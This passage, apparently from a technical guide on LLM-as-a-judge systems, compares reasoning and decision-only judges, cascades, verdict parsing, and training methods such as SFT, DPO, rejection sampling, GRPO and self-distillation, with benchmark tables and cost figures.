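| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 1.8× |

Thinking adds about 10 points on average at every model size, but the gain depends heavily on the task. On harder chat, it changed 22.5% of the 4B model's verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, those figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so most of the extra computing there was wasted.

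The alternatives to thinking helped less overall. Putting seven worked examples in the 4B model's prompt added 4.5 points on average and took eight times the computing. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points at 1.4 times the computing. Safety was the exception. A detailed rubric raised accuracy there to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking, which makes sense because a judge can't work out a company's refusal policy by reasoning.

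Thinking also made the 4B judge harder to distract. The team added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one response, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. Across six such tests, including swapping the order of the responses, thinking raised the average from 85% to 91%. When a model padded the worse response with extra words, the verdict stayed the same 83% of the time with thinking, up from 74% without it.

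The computing figures understate how much time thinking adds in practice, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran the newer Qwen3.5 4B on a laptop with up to 4,000 tokens of thinking. Accuracy on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, but a typical judgment took almost two minutes.

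Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Writing a short explanation before scoring made their judges' expected scores less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Prometheus 2 scored 64.6% on RewardBench with an explanation and 75.2% without one, although it had to use a scale of 1 to 9 instead of the 1 to 5 it was trained on. But when Prometheus 2 chose directly between two responses, removing the explanation lowered its accuracy from 69.7% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing.

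These results are compatible because the harm came from short explanations written before scores by models not trained specifically in reasoning, while Jayarao and colleagues tested direct choices by models that had such training. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that many judges became less consistent when they gave a verdict without an explanation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) concludes from individual cases that reasoning helps when the judge has to check steps, as in maths and code, makes little difference when the better response is obvious, and can do harm when the judge starts to consider irrelevant points.

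A small judge that compares responses directly should therefore probably reason before giving its verdict, especially for maths or code. The evidence for judges that give scores is weaker and comes mostly from models not tuned as judges. A builder can find out which approach works better by training two pilot judges on the same items, one with critiques and one without.

### Judges that output only a decision

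A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Unlike a scalar reward model, it follows written instructions, so the user can change the question. TypeSafe's JEV is a closed model of this kind. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares it with sixteen other evaluators. The table shows its accuracy next to that of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge in the comparison.

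| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference (RewardBench) | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Factuality, with the evidence supplied | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Matching a final answer to a reference | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Objective correctness (JudgeBench) | 78.6 | 93.1 |
| Subtle errors, worse response more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6 | 90.1 |

JEV costs $0.044 per thousand judgments, 0.36% of GPT-6's $12.18, and typically answers in 0.15 seconds instead of 1.89. GPT-6 is an expensive model to compare against, though. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate on the public test sets at half the price, and JEV costs 0.7% as much as Sol. The tie on RewardBench also slightly overstates JEV's accuracy relative to GPT-6. When a team member rechecked disputed labels in a sample of 400 pairs, without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts, GPT-6 scored three points higher than JEV.

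JEV does well when the answer is visible in the text but falls behind when it has to be derived. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles.

Subramanian's experiments suggest that the lack of reasoning matters more than model size. Kev-4B, an open decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, scored 66.6% on JudgeBench. The ordinary Qwen3.5 4B scored about the same without thinking and 17 points higher with thinking.

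Kev-4B reached 88.0% when it only had to check each response against a reference answer, which GPT-5.6 wrote after reasoning about the problem. With the same references, 11 of the 14 decision models in the study scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. This method is especially cheap when many responses share a question. Picking the best of 16 responses cost half a cent per question with JEV and one reference, compared with eight cents when GPT-5.6 reasoned about every response. The method suits only questions with a single correct answer. On a set of precise formatting instructions, Kev-4B was 28% accurate with a reference and 50% accurate when it answered a checklist instead.

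A builder can train a decision model from an open base. Li and colleagues tested nine decision models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. These scored between 85.2% and 89.0% on the public test sets, compared with 88.3% for JEV. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.5% when the verdict was read from its label probabilities, so that method is worth trying before training a model. The obvious drawback of a decision model is that it doesn't write a critique, so the user doesn't learn what was wrong with a response.

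### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge handles every item and a stronger judge handles only those on which the cheap one is unsure. Li and colleagues gave each pair to JEV in both orders. If $p_1(x, y)$ is the probability JEV gives to the first response when it reads $x$ and then $y$, the combined probability that A is better is

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_1(A, B) + 1 - p_1(B, A)\big]$$

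The confidence is $\bar{p}(A)$ or $1 - \bar{p}(A)$, whichever is larger. Suppose JEV gives A a probability of 0.96 when A comes first and gives B 0.10 when B comes first. The average probability for A is 0.93, so a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the verdict. If the confidence is below the threshold, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer.

On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6. It scored 93.4%, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. The small lead may not be real, because the human check of disputed RewardBench pairs favoured GPT-6 far more often than JEV. The saving depends on how hard the items are. The cascade sent 25% of RewardBench pairs to GPT-6, but 65% of JudgeBench pairs. In a live test on 570 pairs from two harder sets, it sent 74% to GPT-6, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the fee.

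The right threshold varies by task, and setting it takes about 100 labelled items. For each item, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d$, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of items. The second term allows for the small sample. Without it, the chosen threshold lost more than two points of accuracy in 40–50% of simulations, compared with about 5% with it.

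A cascade can't catch errors the first judge makes confidently. On 200 general responses with no supporting evidence, JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed 56.0% of the time, so passing these cases to it would have helped little.

Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive LLM judges. When JEV was confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts were wrong in the same way, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades starting with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, so cascades are mainly a way to save money.

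A builder could use a small fine-tuned judge as the first stage of a cascade, but its confidence scores must be good enough to decide which items go to the next stage. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, Subramanian's cascade matched Claude Opus 5.5 when a 27B decision model went first and passed on 17% of items. With Kev-4B first, the cascade passed on 80% and still scored about a point below Opus.

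### Scores, comparisons and ties

Stronger judges seem to benefit more from seeing both responses together. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's best RewardBench result was 90.5% when choosing between two responses and 88.0% when scoring them separately, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse at choosing (74.2%) than at scoring (79.3%). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that the response that scored higher on its own often lost the direct comparison, so a builder should test a judge in the format it will use.

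A small judge can also answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy on LLMBar from 71.8% to 81.1%, but it rarely helped the strongest decision models.

Short scales are a poor choice for picking the best of many responses. When Subramanian had general models score 16 responses from 1 to 6, 10 to 15 responses typically tied for the top score, and Opus 5.5 picked a correct one 67% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 100, 2 to 4 responses tied, and Opus picked a correct one about 91% of the time.

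A finer score is less clearly useful when the goal is to match a level on a human rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the most likely level with the expected level rounded to the nearest whole level. For JEV, the rounded level was clearly better on four of seven datasets and never clearly worse. For Perplexity's Decider, an open decision model, it was better on two and worse on two. The wording of the questions also differed slightly, so the calculation may not explain all of the differences in results.

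In pairwise judging, the builder must decide whether to allow ties. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with a tie added and 70.0% with five degrees of preference. Every RewardBench pair has a winner, which favours a forced choice, but human graders often call ties. A judge with two labels can still report a tie when its probability is close to 0.5, and human-labelled pairs can be used to set the margin. Declaring a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the responses discards useful information. With three options, averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

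Ranking a whole list saves many calls, since six responses make 15 pairs. When GPT-4o ranked six responses directly, it put 86.8% of MT-Bench pairs in the right order, about the same as when it compared them two at a time. Writing out every pairwise comparison before the list lowered this to 83.7%. Direct ranking was also the list format most affected by the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o because they thought the task too hard for their smaller models, so list ranking is risky for a small tuned judge.

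### Templates and unreadable outputs

A program has to find the verdict in the judge's text, so builders usually train the judge to end with a fixed line such as "Verdict: B". Small untuned models often fail to follow this format. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B with a rubric gave no readable verdict on 16% of reasoning items. The 4B model's failure rate was usually below 1%, but was 3.4% on the same items with a rubric.

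Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures by setting to zero the probability of any token that would break the template. It guarantees the form of the answer but not its quality. If the template is a set of named fields, the critique field should come before the verdict field, for the reason given earlier.

The length limit also needs care. *SLMJury* (2026) gave judges only ten tokens for a quick verdict, and models that always reason used all ten before reaching a verdict. Subramanian cut off Qwen3.5's reasoning at the limit and forced a verdict. On LLMBar, 71% of the forced verdicts were correct, compared with 90% of the others, though the items that made the model run over the limit were probably harder.

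For text without such constraints, the program that extracts the verdict should allow differences in layout but reject outputs whose verdict is unclear. A program that takes the first A or B it finds will read "A careful comparison shows that B is better" as a vote for A. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, accepts variants such as "Response A" but rejects conflicting verdicts and unfilled templates such as "A/B/Tie", and it never guesses a verdict from free text. It separately reports how many outputs follow the template exactly and how many contain a readable verdict.

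Unreadable outputs can considerably change a judge's measured accuracy. If a judge gives 900 readable verdicts on 1,000 items and 810 are right, its accuracy is 90% on the readable ones and 81% overall. Li and colleagues count invalid outputs as errors, while Rao and Callison-Burch leave them out, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. One decision model in Subramanian's study scored 46% on long documents because the service rejected many as too long. On the ones the service accepted, the model scored 74%.

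The overall figure better predicts how a judge will perform in use, but the builder should report both, along with the number of unreadable outputs. Failed connections should be counted separately, because a retry usually fixes them. The builder should fix the number of retries in advance and never retry a readable verdict just because it was wrong.

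## Training the judge

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Response A is all in capitals and has 58 Os. Response B has 60 Os but slips into lower case. The gold label is A. Untuned Qwen3 8B counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, yet chose B on the grounds that it had more. Each training method uses this pair differently.

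### Imitating correct critiques

In SFT, a teacher judges the pair, and the builder keeps its output only if the verdict is A. The judge then learns to reproduce that output one token at a time. The loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is everything the judge reads, $y$ is the teacher's critique and verdict, $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the judge, with weights $\theta$, gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

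The training loss weights every token equally, so if the critique has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, most of the loss usually comes from the critique. A judge can lower the loss a lot by learning to imitate the teacher's style, without getting any better at reaching the right verdict.

Atla's *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* describes a failure of this kind. After pure SFT, the judge's critiques closely resembled its training data and its scores were worse than the untuned model's. The team also preferred the untuned model's critique in five of six cases. Six cases is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to include the untuned model in every comparison.

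### Merging two judges

SFT on one format doesn't automatically teach another. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a Mistral model to score single responses and another to compare pairs. They then combined the two sets of weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{point}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{point}}$ and $\theta_{\text{pair}}$ are the weights of the pointwise and pairwise judges, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that is 0.30 in one judge and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20 in the merged judge. Merging works because both judges start from the same base model, so their weights still correspond. The merged judge handles both formats and is no larger than either original.

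Merging worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. The merged judges beat the other open evaluators on all four pairwise benchmarks. On benchmarks unlike their training data, they trailed proprietary models by at most half as much as earlier open judges did. A builder who already has two judges fine-tuned from the same base model can try merging them in minutes.

### Learning from wrong critiques as well

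DPO also makes use of the critique that miscounted the Os and chose B. The builder pairs it with a critique of the same letters that chose A. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For judges, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

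where $y^+$ is the good output, $y^-$ is the bad one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO. The function $\sigma$ is the one from the Bradley-Terry loss. The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the judge stays to the frozen copy, and a higher value keeps it closer.

At the start, the judge and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good output and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes 1.386. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626.

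The bad output in a training pair can come from several sources. *FairJudge* (2026) takes the good output from a stronger teacher and the bad one from the judge in training or a weaker model. For this step, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) uses only the model itself, sampling eight judgments of each response pair and matching correct ones with incorrect ones to make up to four training pairs.

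*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* also explains why wrong critiques help. Right and wrong critiques of the letters share most of their wording, so SFT on the right ones can make the wrong ones more likely too. DPO puts the weight on what differs, which here is the counting and the verdict. But the DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two critiques, so it can fall while the right critique becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one's likelihood drops faster. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* counters this by adding the SFT loss on the right critique.

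The largest DPO project here is *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 680,000 examples to train judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The 8B and 70B judges started from Llama 3.1 and the 12B one from Mistral NeMo. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, the team combined DPO with an SFT loss and used three kinds of preference pair:

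- critiques with verdicts, to teach the judge to explain its decision
- verdicts alone, so that the wording of a critique can't dominate the loss
- "response deduction", in which the model works back from a judgment to the response it describes

The DPO-trained judges had the best overall results across 13 benchmarks, and even the 8B judge beat GPT-4o on the pairwise ones. These results show that DPO works at scale, but they don't isolate its effect, because the competing judges had different base models and data.

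### A vendor's DPO result

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that DPO on about 5,400 pairs raised gpt-oss-120B from 57.9% to 62.6% on RewardBench 2, above GPT-5.2's 61.6%. Together AI sells the fine-tuning service it used.

The company split the benchmark, RewardBench 2, into 1,498 examples for training and 297 for testing, and made 5,407 training pairs from the first group. GPT-5.2 was not fine-tuned on these pairs. No example appears in both groups, but the questions and labels come from the same sources, so the test measures how well the fine-tuned model learned RewardBench 2.

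The winning margin is also only three examples out of 297, with 186 correct (62.6%) against 183 (61.6%). Qwen3 235B got 186 without any tuning, and DPO lowered it to 182. GPT-5.2 also chose the worse response less often than any untuned open model (43 times, against 57 for gpt-oss-120B). Its score was lower because it had 71 ties, which the company attributes to verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

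The one training pair the company shows is also odd, because it contains a good and a bad answer to a question about flashing lights on a laptop but no judgment of either. DPO on such pairs trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. The gain of 14 examples for gpt-oss-120B suggests that tuning may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the tuned model is a better judge than GPT-5.2.

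### SFT on the judge's own critiques

A teacher's critiques may use reasoning that a smaller judge can't reproduce. The judge can instead write its own critiques, and the builder can keep those that reach the right verdict. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used this method, called rejection sampling, to train the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples. The examples cover pairwise comparisons, single ratings, finding the wrong step in a solution, and checking answers with or without a reference.

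The judge would write four critiques of the two letters. If it chose A in two of them, the team would keep one of those two at random. If it never chose A, the team would drop the example. After each large batch of examples, the team ran SFT on the critiques it had kept, and the updated judge wrote the critiques for the next batch. The batches had 50,000 examples for the 8B judge and 250,000 for the 20B one.

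Within each batch, training began with examples on which all four critiques were right and ended with those on which only one was. This order raised the 8B judge's score for finding wrong steps from 53.4 to 58.0 but made almost no difference to pairwise judging. The team also removed the critique from 40% of the 8B judge's examples and 60% of the 20B judge's, to train the verdict directly.

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B. FARE-8B started from the pretrained Qwen3 8B because the team considered the ordinary chat version over-trained. FARE-8B first went through one round of SFT on outputs from Qwen2.5 32B, so its training relied partly on a teacher model. The table includes the chat version for comparison. PPE Correctness contains pairs of right and wrong answers, When2Call covers decisions about whether to use a tool, and ProcessBench involves finding the first wrong step in a maths solution.

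| Test | Qwen3 8B chat | FARE-8B, start | FARE-8B, trained | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 52.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.8 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 79.9 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call | 64.8 | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | 56.7 | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

Both judges improved on every test, but the gains are uneven. The largest pairwise gains are on When2Call, and the training data includes preference pairs from the same project. On PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, FARE-8B is still slightly behind the Qwen3 chat model, which had no judge training. The gpt-oss-20B scores come from its low reasoning setting, so a builder who can run the model with more reasoning might get some of FARE-20B's gain without training.

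Xu and colleagues point out that FARE-8B beats J1-8B, a judge trained with RL, by 13.7 points on JudgeBench. FARE's starting model already scored 6.3 points higher than the finished J1-8B, so nearly half of that lead existed before the main training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether rejection sampling is better than RL.

FARE can also serve as a base model. FARE-20B already scored 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B at judging software tests, and one more round of training on 15,000 code comparisons added another 10.5 points.

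### Rewarding correct verdicts

In RL with verifiable rewards, the judge writes several critiques of the letters, and a program checks only the verdicts. The simplest reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{V} = V^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ is the gold label. Many teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with others for the same input:

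$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for output $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_i$ is the output's advantage. Training makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those of outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight critiques choose A, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Most versions of GRPO also limit how much one update can change the judge.

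A critique can earn the full reward by luck, since a judge that guesses is right half the time. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewarding the judge only if it is right in both response orders, which is the same standard that consistent accuracy uses.

J1 trains an 8B judge from Llama 3.1 Instruct and a 70B judge from Llama 3.3 Instruct, both on 22,000 synthetic pairs. In 17,000 of the pairs, the request came from a real chatbot user, and a model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of that request. The other 5,000 pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer to a maths problem. J1 uses RL, while an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO, so the two systems allow a fairly direct comparison of the methods.

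| Test | 8B untuned | 8B DPO | 8B RL | 70B untuned | 70B DPO | 70B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |

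RL is clearly better at 8B. At 70B, its lead is small on most tests, and its 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to only about 12 pairs. EvalPlanner also learned to plan each evaluation before carrying it out, so the training method isn't the only difference. Whitehouse and colleagues chose their final models by RewardBench score, so the RewardBench row is the least trustworthy.

The first row matters most if the judge is meant to agree with people. On about 10,000 human votes, neither method changed the 70B model's score by more than half a point. The large gains are on tests with definite right answers or deliberately planted differences, and the team built its training pairs in the same ways.

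The same pairs can train a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and earns the reward if the better response has the higher score. The 8B version, trained without numerical human ratings, scored 58.5 on PPE Correctness, close to the pairwise judge's 59.2.

### A more detailed reward

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B Instruct with GRPO on the JudgeLM dataset, using GPT-4's scores as labels. The judge reasons first, then scores both responses from 1 to 10. The reward has four parts.

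| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the output follows the template, −0.5 if a score is outside 1–10, −1 for serious errors |
| Winner | 2 if the scores give the same result as GPT-4's (first, second or tie), −1.5 if not |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores match GPT-4's, 0.6 if the result is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total, otherwise 0 |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the result is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

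If GPT-4 scored two responses 9 and 6, a judge that gives the same scores receives a reward of 4.2. A judge that gives 8 and 6 receives 3.6, and one that gives 6 and 9 receives −0.5. Removing the last two parts of the reward lowered the 7B judge's agreement with human labels from 78.3% to 75.8%. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning didn't raise agreement.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same models with SFT. The table shows agreement with GPT-4's labels on the JudgeLM test set and with human labels on the PandaLM test set.

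| Model and labels | Untuned | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GPT-4 labels | 72.3 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| 7B, GPT-4 labels | 76.9 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| 3B, human labels | 68.5 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| 7B, human labels | 64.0 | 73.6 | 78.3 |

Judges trained with SFT and RL perform almost equally well on data like the training set, but the RL judges do five to seven points better on human labels from another dataset. This fits the idea that SFT judges learn patterns specific to the training data while RL judges learn something more general. Another possible explanation is that the SFT judges scored without reasoning first, because JudgeLM's examples put the scores before the critique.

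The paper also argues that SFT helps least, and RL most, on questions that need reasoning. Each trend line behind this claim has only five points, one per question category, so the claim is a reasonable guess at best.

### Giving the judge a Python tool

None of these rewards makes a language model good at counting characters. TIR-Judge, from Xu and colleagues, can write a short Python program, read the result and continue its critique. When comparing the two letters, it counted the Os and checked the capitals with code, then chose A.

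The team trained Qwen3 4B and 8B on about 26,000 preference pairs. The judge receives a reward of 1 if the verdict, format and tool use are all correct, 0.1 if only the verdict is correct, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. It can run code at most three times, and on safety and general chat it gets the full reward only if it runs no code.

One version, Distill, began with SFT on 10,000 correct judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, Zero, started with RL and used no teacher. The resulting model generated four new judgments for each item, and the team kept a correct one with as few tool calls as possible. They then ran SFT on the original model with these judgments and repeated RL. The table shows pairwise results at 8B. IFBench tests whether a response follows precise instructions, and CodeJudgeBench covers code.

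| Test | Untuned | Untuned, with Python | Distill | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | 61.3 | 52.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

Giving Python to an untrained judge either didn't help or made it worse. After training, the versions with and without a teacher each won three of the six tests, so the teacher wasn't necessary here. The 4B model's gains look even larger, but before tuning it scored about 35% on two sets of pairs where guessing gets 50%. Many of its outputs probably had no readable verdict, which exaggerates the improvement.

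In a separate test with the same data, Xu and colleagues switched off the Python tool during RL. The judge with the tool did better on reasoning and precise instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. A team whose judge will score only advice or fiction can skip the tool.

### Learning from the reasons people give

A reward for the final verdict applies equally to every token in a critique. If the judge picks the wrong response because it gave originality more weight than accuracy, the reward doesn't identify which part of the critique led to the error. People who label pairs of responses often write down their reasons, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses those reasons as training data.

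The method runs one model with two prompts. The "student" reads the question and both responses and writes a critique. The "teacher" is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also reads the human reason, usually a sentence or two. At every token of the student's critique, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

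$T$ is the number of tokens in the critique, $s_t$ is the prompt and the critique so far, $z$ is the human reason, which is needed only during training, and $\pi$ gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

The reason affects the teacher in two ways. In one example, the phrase "difficult to read" made the teacher almost certain that the next criterion should be readability. In another, the student was 83% sure that originality came next, but the human reason made the teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including correctness. Hong and colleagues suspected that copying the first kind of change teaches the judge particular words, while the second keeps it open to more criteria. They measured the change with

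$$\Delta H_t = H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) - H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z))$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They then masked the 70% of tokens with the highest values, which means that those tokens didn't count in the loss.

The table compares this with ordinary RL on the same human-labelled pairs. The averages combine RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The 30B model is Qwen3 30B-A3B.

| Training | 4B average | 30B average | 30B chat (RM-Bench) | 30B maths (RewardBench 2) |
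|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, verdict reward | 76.14 | 80.31 | 74.07 | 87.43 |
| Self-distillation, all tokens | 77.70 | 80.17 | 76.74 | 81.42 |
| Self-distillation, 70% masked | 79.04 | 82.50 | 80.53 | 84.15 |

Masking added 1.3 points at 4B and 2.3 at 30B. The method did best on chat, where the choice of criteria matters, while RL remained better in maths. The reason masking works is less certain. At 4B, keeping the opposite 30% of tokens scored 78.35, less than a point lower, although at 30B the gap was over three points. The true gains may be smaller, because each setting had only one training run and the 70% setting is the best of those the team tried on the same two benchmarks.

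Short human reasons also work better than long generated ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a detailed rubric for each pair, about eight times as long as the human reason, the masked 4B judge averaged 77.65. Builders who collect human labels should ask for a one-sentence reason with each, because writing one takes little effort and the reason is hard to recover later.

### Choosing a method

A builder with gold labels but no critiques can start with rejection sampling. The judge generates four or more critiques per item, and those whose verdicts match the gold label become SFT data. Pairing them with the critiques that got the item wrong gives DPO data. These pairs need no extra sampling, so little is lost if DPO doesn't improve on SFT in a pilot.

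RL mostly beat SFT and DPO in the comparisons above, especially for small judges and checkable tasks. When the labels come with written reasons, masked self-distillation did better than RL on average. RL also costs more than SFT or DPO because the judge has to write new critiques throughout training. Each round of RL for TIR-Judge took 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and a full run took one to two days. At $2 per GPU-hour, a full run costs roughly $400 to $800. Most teams can afford that once, but not for every experiment.

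### Full training or adapters

Full training changes every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is $m \times n$, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This saves most of the extra memory that training needs.

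Adapters can be enough to train a judge. Cao and colleagues used them for the Qwen3.5 judges whose accuracy rose by five to nine points. There is little direct evidence on whether full training would have done better, so it makes sense to run the pilots with adapters and try full training only for the final candidate.

### Learning rate and epochs

An epoch is one pass over the training data. The published settings give a reasonable range to start from.

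| Judge | Method | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B, code version | SFT | 0.00001 (peak) | 3 |
| TIR-Judge | SFT | 0.000002 | 1 |
| TIR-Judge | RL | 0.000001 | 2 |
| JudgeLRM 3B | RL | 0.0000003 | 1 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | RL | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Hong and colleagues, 4B | RL | 0.000001 | 3 |
| Hong and colleagues, 4B | Self-distillation | 0.000005 | 3 |
| Together AI | DPO with LoRA | 0.000005 | 3 |

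The learning rates for RL are mostly lower than the others. Adapters usually tolerate higher rates than full training, so a builder who switches between them needs to search for a new rate. The learning rate is worth tuning before changing the data, given how much it affected the results of Malik and colleagues.

Judges are normally trained for one to three epochs. More epochs on a small SFT dataset mainly teach the judge to repeat the data, and the 70B Latxa judge gave more top scores with each epoch.

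### Choosing the saved checkpoint

The last checkpoint isn't always the best, so the builder should save several during training and test each on human-labelled items that the judge hasn't seen. Training loss is a poor guide because it keeps falling while a judge memorises its examples.

The held-out items need checking for copies of training items. When Hong and colleagues cleaned HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, about 918 of the 1,553 remaining validation items were identical to items in the training set. A builder who chose a checkpoint by its score on those validation items would have favoured the one that had memorised the most training data.

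The winning checkpoint's score is also slightly too high, because it won partly by luck. With 300 items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints could easily score a point or two above its true accuracy. The builder should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of human labels and measure its final accuracy on another.

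## Checking the judge against human ratings

A judge can score well on held-out items that resemble its training data even if its ratings differ from those of the human raters it replaces. To check for this, the builder has to compare its ratings with human ratings of the outputs it will actually grade.

### Making the validation set

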